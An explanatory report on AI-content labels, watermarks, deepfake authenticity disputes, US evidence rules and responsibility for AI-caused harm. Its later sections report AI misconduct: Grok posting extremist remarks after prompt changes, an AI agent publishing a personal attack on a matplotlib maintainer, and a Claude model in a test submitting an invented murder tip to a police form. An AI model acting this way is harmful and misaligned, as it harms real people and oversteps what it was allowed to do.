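In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label when it found standard AI signals in a file or the uploader disclosed AI use. Photographers objected because the label also appeared on real photographs they had lightly adjusted in programs such as Photoshop. Viewers could easily conclude from the label that the whole scene was artificial.

Meta changed its label's wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the notice for edited pictures from below the user's name into a menu, as The Verge reported. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes the aim as penalising photographers less. The move reduces the harm to photographers, but it also hides AI edits that change what a picture means.

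Few people look for the details behind a label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on them or took some other action just over 60 million times, about once in every 17,000 displays. Many people may have understood the label without clicking, but hardly anyone would have read an explanation of what AI had changed.

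Classifiers can make a different kind of error by flagging a picture that no AI tool has touched. YouTube started using automatic detection in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), creators can correct a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it. These exceptions are sensible because a signed record is much better evidence than a classifier's guess. However, a dishonest creator can use the correction option to remove an accurate label. Instagram instead lets creators request a review, and admits that its systems "may not always get this right".

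None of the audits measures how often platforms wrongly label real content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with a platform's AI label in which they could see no clear signs of AI, even after long inspection. The platforms may have had metadata that the annotators couldn't see, or the labels may have been wrong.

### How labels change belief

Labels make people more doubtful about pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans a social media post, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. The post contained an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, this moves an average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to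 about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, to about the 39th percentile.

Behaviour changed less. Across all the labels, people were slightly less willing to share the posts, but the "AI-generated" label on its own had little effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment. In the second experiment, combining a statement that AI had generated the image with a warning that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

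Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. But labels can also make readers doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself. If the medical board used a chatbot to draft a correction clearing the doctor and labelled it, some patients would probably believe it less.

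Labels seem to affect how readers respond to arguments less than how they respond to pictures or headlines. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds.

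The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may have a small effect, but the data give little support for a reduction in persuasion of more than about a fifth. The messages relied on evidence and concerned policies on which few people had firm views. Readers can assess such an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a picture persuades partly because people take it as a record of a real event. The claim that the board suspended the doctor is more like a headline than an argument, because patients have to rely on the source.

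### Warnings that viewers believe but don't fully use

A video can influence people even after they accept that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to confess to taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

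In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those told beforehand that this specific video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a control group, for whom background noise covered the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect, though each of these groups had fewer than 50 people. Clark and Lewandowsky found that the video still influenced even participants who said they believed the warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two further experiments, also found that a specific warning only partly reduced judgements of guilt.

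Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. The official, his crime and the video were all fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Repeating the experiment with more participants would address the small samples but not this doubt.

In the second experiment, a false warning also made real evidence less persuasive. When viewers were told that a real recording of the confession was a deepfake, their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the rating for the real video to 1.49. It lowered the rating for the deepfake to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but did not make people more likely to think that the video was fake. General warnings may therefore make people more suspicious of videos without helping them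 tell real ones from fake ones.

### Do unlabelled posts gain credibility?

If a platform labels some AI pictures, readers may take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

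Labels lowered the ratings of AI images by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations), and "Misleading" worked no better than "AI-generated". Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). The increase was significant for real photographs, where more trust is a benefit. It was smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, but the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

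A rough calculation shows when partial labelling would do more harm than good. Suppose that every unlabelled fake gains 0.019, regardless of how many fakes the platform labels. If c is the share of fakes with a label, the gains and losses cancel when

0.091 × c = 0.019 × (1 − c),

which gives c ≈ 0.17. Labels would then reduce average belief in fakes as long as the platform labelled more than about 17% of them. The 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found is above this level, so the side effect is not a good reason to stop labelling. But the average hides who gains. If the doctor's portrait is among the unlabelled pictures, labels on other people's fakes could make it slightly more believable.

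### Informing readers or preventing harm

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn of its potential to mislead. Fairly good evidence supports using AI labels to explain how content was made. Most people believe the labels and adjust their view of whether a picture is real. The main obstacle is coverage, which platforms can improve by reading each other's metadata.

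The evidence for preventing harm is much weaker. If a platform labels 33% of deepfakes and each label removes 63% of a deepfake's influence, labelling removes about 21% of their total influence. The real figure is probably lower, because Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning in plain words before the video, whereas a platform shows a small label beside it. An AI label on the portrait would also apply only to the picture, so a patient could correctly conclude that it is synthetic and still believe that the board suspended the doctor. A warning that the claim is false would address the harm directly, but somebody would have to check the claim first.

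Defenders of labelling can reply that marks also help journalists, moderators and researchers, who have more time and better tools than ordinary readers. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms, most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had generally survived. The journalist could therefore check a copy of the portrait from the agent's post with those tools. A positive result would give her a good reason to call the medical board before publishing.

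The tools can miss AI-generated content, though. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot failed to report a watermark in a marked video after the user first submitted an unmarked image in the same chat. The site advises starting a new chat for each file. A guide for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union, EBU (2026), reports that Google's detector missed an AI image in a photograph of a screen, and that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Professionals can learn these limits and follow up a negative result in other ways, but a patient scrolling through a feed can't be expected to do so.

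Moderators can use marks that the public never sees. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a platform ignored the mark, and outsiders can't easily check what the platform did with it. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no way to search for labelling decisions. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect labels from the posts themselves because the platforms' official research interfaces leave them out. They recommend adding labelling results to the database and giving outside auditors more detailed signals.

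## Disputes over whether AI made the content

When a clip reaches the public without a label and detectors find nothing, people may still dispute whether AI made it. Some pass off fakes as real, and others dismiss real material as fake. Three well-known disputes from 2024 and 2025 depended on network records, odd details in the footage and officials' statements. Neither a watermark nor signed metadata decided any of them.

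### The Pikesville recording

An audio clip began to spread online on 17 January 2024. In it, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. One Instagram account that shared the clip had 261,000 followers, according to Segelbaum and Griffin's *'Life will never be the same'* (2025). Eiswert temporarily lost his post while the school investigated.

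Police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's former athletic director, on 25 April, 14 weeks after the clip appeared. They said he had used the school's network to access OpenAI software and fake the recording, as Lapin reported in *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal* (2024). According to press accounts of the charging document, an outside analyst under contract with the FBI found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, and another at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. The analysts' findings suggested that the clip was fake, but the police needed other records to connect it to a person.

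Darien took a plea deal in April 2025, more than 15 months after the clip appeared. He entered an Alford plea, acknowledging the evidence against him without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail for disrupting school operations, Newsday reported. Prosecutors dropped the other charges. No trial tested whether AI had made the clip. The offence doesn't require AI, since a good impersonator could have disrupted the school just as badly.

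A watermark that survived reposting might have cleared Eiswert within a day or so if somebody had the right detector. It would not have identified the person behind the clip. It might not have settled whether the recording was genuine either, because an AI tool that only removes noise could also watermark a real recording. If the clip had no watermark, Eiswert would still have had to prove that he never said those words.

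### Fabricated witnesses in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, the plaintiffs represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favour without a trial, and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. She came to suspect that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, which Austin lists in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*.

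Two of the nine exhibits appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas. According to the passages of the order that EDRM quotes, her face had almost no expression and the footage looped, whereas another exhibit seemed to show her in a real conversation. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the judge also found that the speech was monotone and lacked natural pauses, and that the mouth did not match the words. At a hearing on 12 June, one plaintiff mentioned that some witnesses had died or that she could not reach them, which made the judge more suspicious.

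On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she should not end the case. They tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. The video's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 as the camera. The judge replied that Apple's AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and need a much newer phone, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). Anyone can edit ordinary metadata like this, and she accepted it only for the sake of argument, but it was useful because it undermined the story of the people who had submitted it.

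Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit on 9 September, three months after the hearing. She considered a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, as the law firm PilieroMazza explains. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* reports that the plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved AI made the video, and that she refused on 6 November.

A watermark would have made that last argument much harder to sustain, but the ruling did not depend on one, because fabricated testimony abuses a court's process whether a party uses a model or hires an actor. These videos were crude, and more convincing ones are a bigger worry. A judge may notice nothing wrong with a synthetic witness who blinks and pauses in the right places. A watermark might then expose the fake. Requiring the witness to appear and answer questions might too, and that also works on unmarked fakes.

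### The White House window

On 1 September 2025 a video spread online of dark objects falling from an upper window of the White House. Officials indicated that it was real, and one told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance" (*Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later, on 2 September, President Trump told reporters that the video had to be fake, said that the windows were sealed, and blamed AI. He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Fortune, 2025).

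Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, reviewed the video and found no watermark. The shadows, including that of a falling bag, were physically consistent, and the flags moved without the usual signs of AI video, according to Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window*. No court or agency ruled on the matter. The best evidence was the officials' own account, which reporters had before Trump raised any doubt, and Farid's analysis supported it.

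The missing watermark was very weak evidence that the video was real, since a fake from a model that doesn't add watermarks would have lacked one too. A signed record from the phone that filmed the window would have been better evidence, if posting the video to Instagram had not removed it.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named the tactic that Trump described. They called it the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gets from escaping responsibility by dismissing real evidence as fake. They argued that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because denials become more plausible. Campaigns that teach people to doubt what they see can therefore help liars as well as their victims.

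Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed opponents and tried to rally the politician's supporters. Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician across party lines and helped more than silence or an apology. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

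Those results suggest that Trump had little to gain by disputing a video. But Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before convincing AI video became widely available, so the exception for video may have weakened since. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, false warnings made viewers of a real confession less sure of the speaker's guilt. This supports that possibility only indirectly, because the experimenters gave the warnings, and an accused politician has a much more obvious motive to lie.

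The doctor has the opposite problem. She is telling the truth when she says that the story about her is false and the portrait synthetic, but a doctor whom the board really had suspended could say the same. The more often people hear that excuse from liars, the less likely they are to believe her honest denial without evidence from another source, such as the medical board.

### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

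In July 2026 a watermark helped settle a public dispute. Senator Mitch McConnell had been out of sight for weeks after going into hospital when, on 7 July, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran it through OpenAI's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark, as Payne describes in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (2026). Payne also pointed to tangled tubes and warped monitors, and found no credible news report of the scene. Snopes, another fact-checking site, also used SynthID on a fake hospital picture of McConnell. The watermark had survived screenshots as people shared the picture on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

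On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, with his wife beside him and a newspaper in his hand. Social media users quickly claimed that AI had made it or that it dated from 2023, and X's chatbot Grok repeated the claim about the date. McCullough's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026), which PolitiFact published the next day, reports that Google's and OpenAI's tools found no mark in the photograph, though this again proved little.

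PolitiFact therefore needed other evidence. Matthew Stamm, who researches multimedia forensics at Drexel University, looked for traces of AI in the pixels and found none. Farid's team found none in the faces or lighting. PolitiFact found no earlier copy of the photograph online. The newspaper in the picture was consistent with that day's *Washington Post* sports page. This helped date the photograph, which an AI detector could not do.

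People still shared a sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text, as proof that the photograph was synthetic. Thompson found in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (2026) that AI had generated the close-up. Enlarging the real photograph only produces bigger, blurrier text.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. In October, Google opened a public website that checks for SynthID marks in content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools, according to Novak's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026). Novak had made a picture of Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's Gemini chatbot told him that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men, but the entire picture was synthetic.

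Later that month Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google then updated the tool. If the politicians were right, the detector had given their opponents a credible reason to dismiss real pictures. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all of its articles on fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

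### How American courts decide authenticity

Unlike fact-checkers, who can publish a verdict with caveats, a court has to decide whether a jury may see the evidence. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. The other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

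Testimony from a witness with relevant knowledge normally meets this standard. If a federal court had heard a case about the Pikesville clip, a colleague who honestly thought she recognised the principal's voice could probably have got the clip before the jury. The low threshold spares courts a long inquiry into every photograph and text message, most of which nobody disputes. It also relies on judges and jurors being able to recognise a fake, or at least to know when they can't. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question that assumption in a forthcoming article, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

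The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted an amendment for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but is holding it in reserve. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, sets out the text. A party that claims generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party did so, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises a voice would not ordinarily be enough to meet this higher standard, because a good voice clone would also fool the witness.

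Watermarks would help the two sides unequally under this rule. A detected mark should usually be enough to start the inquiry, though the judge would still have to ask whether AI had invented the content or only cleaned it up. The other party would then need the original device, a signed record from the camera, or witnesses to the event itself. Someone facing an unmarked fake might have to pay for a forensic expert before the judge would look into it. An unsupported claim of a deepfake is not enough, but a specific denial under oath is some evidence, so it is unclear how the draft would treat a person who has only his own sworn testimony that he never said the words.

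The committee's main reason for waiting is that courts have seen few deepfakes. Only fifteen judges reported dealing with the issue in a Federal Judicial Center survey released in March 2026, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. That is a fair reason not to burden every lawsuit with a new procedure, but a survey can count only the fakes that somebody noticed. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to lead to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, but the fabrication did not come to light in open court until a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It is unclear whether he used AI, though the harm to the person he falsely implicated would be the same either way.

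Courts already have some protection against the liar's dividend. According to Furman's report, judges can exclude evidence that merely shows how easy faking is, and can stop lawyers from alleging fakery without basis. In one New York case, a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after his lawyer told the jury, without support, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Canadian judges have similar guidance. In 2025, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage, according to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

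### When the detector's report is the evidence

Proposed Rule 707 deals with a different problem, evidence that everybody agrees came from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. If a party offered such a result without an expert, and the result would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence. After complaints that this was too broad, the committee narrowed the rule to AI in May 2026. The committee also added a requirement to notify the opposing party and a presumption that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain the system.

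The revised rule could easily apply to AI detectors. Suppose the doctor sues and offers a printout from a public checking site that reports her portrait is synthetic. Under the revised Rule 707, she would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the detector works and how often it is wrong. That requirement seems sensible given Full Fact's findings, but an expert would cost her far more than the free check did. She might find it easier to use the printout at an earlier stage, because a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible is generally not bound by the evidence rules and could consider the printout without an expert.

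Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were moving towards shelving the work on AI altogether, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, federal judges have to handle alleged deepfakes under Rule 901, which sets a low threshold.

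## Disputes over which step caused the harm

Proving that AI produced something does not establish who is responsible for the harm. In six well-known cases from 2024 to 2026, hardly anyone doubted that AI was involved, but the people and companies along the pipeline disagreed about which step had gone wrong, or could not tell. Phone records, emails, confessions and companies' own logs were far more useful for identifying that step than any mark in the content.

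### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, later fined the man behind the calls. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the calls were made and delivered.

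Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for. On the morning of 20 January he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150. Kramer then gave a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a phone number to display as the caller ID. The number led to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name and knew nothing about the calls. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation, and Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle some of them.

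The false caller ID helped expose the scheme, because confused voters rang the former chair that evening. Investigators traced the calls back through the phone companies. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo, Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client. Judging by the dates on the subpoena replies, the FCC had Kramer's name by 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false caller ID. The magician went public on 23 February and said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

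Pindrop, a voice security company, also analysed the audio and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had generated it. This supported the magician's story but did not show which of ElevenLabs' many customers had made the audio. A watermark would have pointed to the same company, which could perhaps have looked up the account. That would have led investigators to the magician, but they would still have needed him or his emails to trace the audio to Kramer.

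By then the facts were mostly agreed. Kramer said that the magician and the calling firm hadn't known what he was planning. He had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but according to Fortune (2024) he said he acted alone. He also denied that the calls had kept voters at home, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Even so, the authorities had mixed results when they tried to hold people responsible.

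The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for transmitting a misleading caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. The fine was $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, doubled because of their seriousness. The FCC had confirmed on 8 February that its robocall restrictions cover AI voices, but the fine didn't depend on that, because a human impressionist using the same false number would have broken the same law.

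Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought (WBUR, 2024). American carriers digitally sign the caller ID and state how sure they are that the caller may use the number, and the FCC had accused Lingo of giving the false number the highest rating. The calls therefore carried signed metadata that made a false origin look more credible, much as Nikon's camera did when it signed an AI-generated picture.

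New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges. His defence argued that the national party didn't recognise the primary, so there was no real vote to suppress, and that Biden was neither a declared candidate nor named in the message. Jurors don't give reasons, so it isn't clear which argument persuaded them. The state had a confession, the emails and the phone records, but tracing an output to a person isn't enough to hold them liable if the law doesn't clearly cover what they did.

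### False citations in Lacey v. State Farm

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, sent a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom a federal court had appointed to handle disputes over documents. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The sanctions order from the Central District of California (2025) and the lawyers' sworn statements attached to it show how the errors passed from one person to the next.

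Trent Copeland, a partner at the law firm Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. He did some of the research for a brief with Google's Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, and on 9 April he emailed an outline to two lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, wrote the brief from the outline and added cases of his own. He checked those cases but believed somebody had already checked Copeland's. His colleague Ryan Keech sent some general comments. Keech and Copeland both assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm filed the brief on 14 April.

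Wilner looked up two of the citations that afternoon, couldn't verify them and emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they sent a new version that removed those two errors but contained about half a dozen others. The covering email described the two citations as "inadvertently included". Wilner learned about the AI tools only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath, which they did on 18 April. He wrote that the false authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order. Other lawyers could then have cited the order, and readers would have had much less reason to doubt it.

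Copeland accepted the blame, saying "This problem began with me—full stop". But he didn't know whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had copied something down wrongly. Wilner attributed the problem to the AI tools but didn't establish which of the three had invented the cases. Their search histories might have shown this, but he didn't need them. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and found that both firms had acted recklessly. He threw out the briefs, denied Lacey's motion for documents although she was not at fault, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either. Wilner didn't sanction any individual lawyer.

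Wilner could resolve the case without finding the original error because American lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before they file anything. That duty applies wherever the error came from, and it falls on the people whose names are on the document. It is also easy to meet, since a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes. A similar duty on the journalist in the doctor's story would require one call to the medical board.

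AI did matter to Wilner in one respect. He criticised Copeland for passing on the outline without saying where it came from, because this put the colleagues who relied on it at risk. A note in the email would have been easy to add and might well have prompted someone to check. A watermark would have been a poor substitute, because a citation with a one-sentence quotation is too short for reliable detection and the lawyers had mixed the false citations with genuine ones they had found by hand.

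### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, though the list credited them to real authors. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to compile the list without checking the result. King Features, a Hearst company that supplies material to newspapers, distributed the supplement. Readers spotted the invented titles, and on 20 May, two days after the *Sun-Times* printed the list, Buscaglia told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and that the mistake was his.

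King Features stopped working with him, saying he had broken its AI policy. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement, and that the paper had assumed the supplier would edit it. The two accounts are compatible, and as in the Lacey case, everyone relied on a check that had not been done.

Buscaglia's confession explains how the false titles got onto the list, but not how they got into print. He could have caught them most easily, because he had the list and needed only to search for 15 books. King Features was the next best place to catch them, because one editor there could have protected every newspaper that bought the supplement, while each newspaper could protect only its own readers. A rule that makes only the last publisher responsible would have several newspapers repeat the same check. It would also give them a reason to demand proof that their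 supplier had checked the list, which may be the more useful effect.

A watermark was more likely to help here than in most text cases because the fifteen book descriptions add up to several hundred words. King Features also banned undisclosed AI use, so a positive result would have been enough to make an editor look more closely. This assumes that the AI tool marked its text, that Buscaglia pasted it in mostly unchanged, and that King Features had access to the right detector.

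### Grok in May and July 2025

In the Grok cases, the possible causes all lay inside one company. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with each user's message. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to have staff monitor the bot at all hours.

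On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and restored old instructions. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it echoed users with extremist views.

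These posts appeared on Grok's own account, so everyone knew Grok had generated them, and a watermark would have added no information. It was unclear whether an employee, the instructions, the surrounding code or the model was to blame, and xAI held nearly all the evidence.

Outsiders could see the posts and when they appeared. After May they could also read Grok's published prompts, which included a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July as the posts spread. Many observers took it to be the cause, but xAI's later explanation focused on other instructions. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute from the published file because they couldn't confirm that the bot on X was running on that text alone.

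A researcher could have tried each set of instructions on the same model through xAI's programming interface and compared the answers. If the version there matched the one on X, this would show whether the instructions could produce such posts, but not whether the bot had received them on 8 July or who had added them. Outsiders could not test the claim that the change behind the May incident was unauthorised, because they would have needed xAI's internal access records, which the company didn't publish.

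xAI's claim that the July fault was independent of the model is also only partly convincing. Although nobody may have altered the model's weights, the harm required both the instructions and a model that responded to them by praising Hitler. Changing either could have prevented the posts, since a different model might have refused. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame old code that it could delete, because it launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. If xAI had given an outside body a daily hash of the full prompt, investigators could have tested part of its account later.

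### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution. A post on the agent's blog then attacked him by name, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his motives.

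At first Shambaugh could not tell whether the agent had decided to write the post, its operator had ordered it, or a person had written it and posted it under the agent's name. The agent's accounts didn't reveal who ran it. Its public activity on GitHub continued day and night for more than two days, which makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything. But one short instruction from the operator would have been enough to start the attack, and it would not have appeared on GitHub.

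About a week later the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as an experiment, said they had given it little guidance, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted on its own.

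He may well be right, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from an unidentified person with an obvious reason to blame the software. Complete logs, including every message the operator sent, would be much better evidence, but they would have to come from the operator.

Whether the operator ordered the attack may matter less than it seems for deciding who is responsible. Even if the operator's account is entirely true, the operator wrote or approved the personality file, gave the agent a blog and let it publish without asking. Unlike the agent, the operator could also apologise meaningfully, pay compensation or change the settings. The answer would matter more for deciding how severely to treat the operator, because ordering an attack on a stranger is worse than failing to prevent one.

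A watermark wouldn't have identified the operator either. The operator said the agent switched between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything it did. At best, a watermark would have led to one of those providers, which might have had a customer's name on file. An agent identifier linked to a verified person would have given Shambaugh someone to contact on the first day.

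A later step added a new error. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. An AI tool had produced them while a reporter was using it to prepare the article. Shambaugh pointed this out, and the site retracted the article and apologised. This dispute was short because Shambaugh knew what he had said and the publication had an editor who could be held to account.

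### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote as an invented witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the case page. The police system marked the notification as spam, and the tip never reached investigators.

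Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company had begun reviewing records of its tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and later moving to less serious incidents. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, a date also given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers, who had not noticed the tip before, then found the matching entry in their own records.

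The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police say that Anthropic shut down the test on 28 September. If so, the company knew enough that day to stop the test, and it is hard to see why a short warning had to wait another nine days.

Anthropic and the police also described the act differently. Anthropic said that Claude seemed only to have been producing example content for its task. The police objected to a system presenting invented information as though it came from a person who knew something about a killing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the form did not include the context from Anthropic's test that made the text an example.

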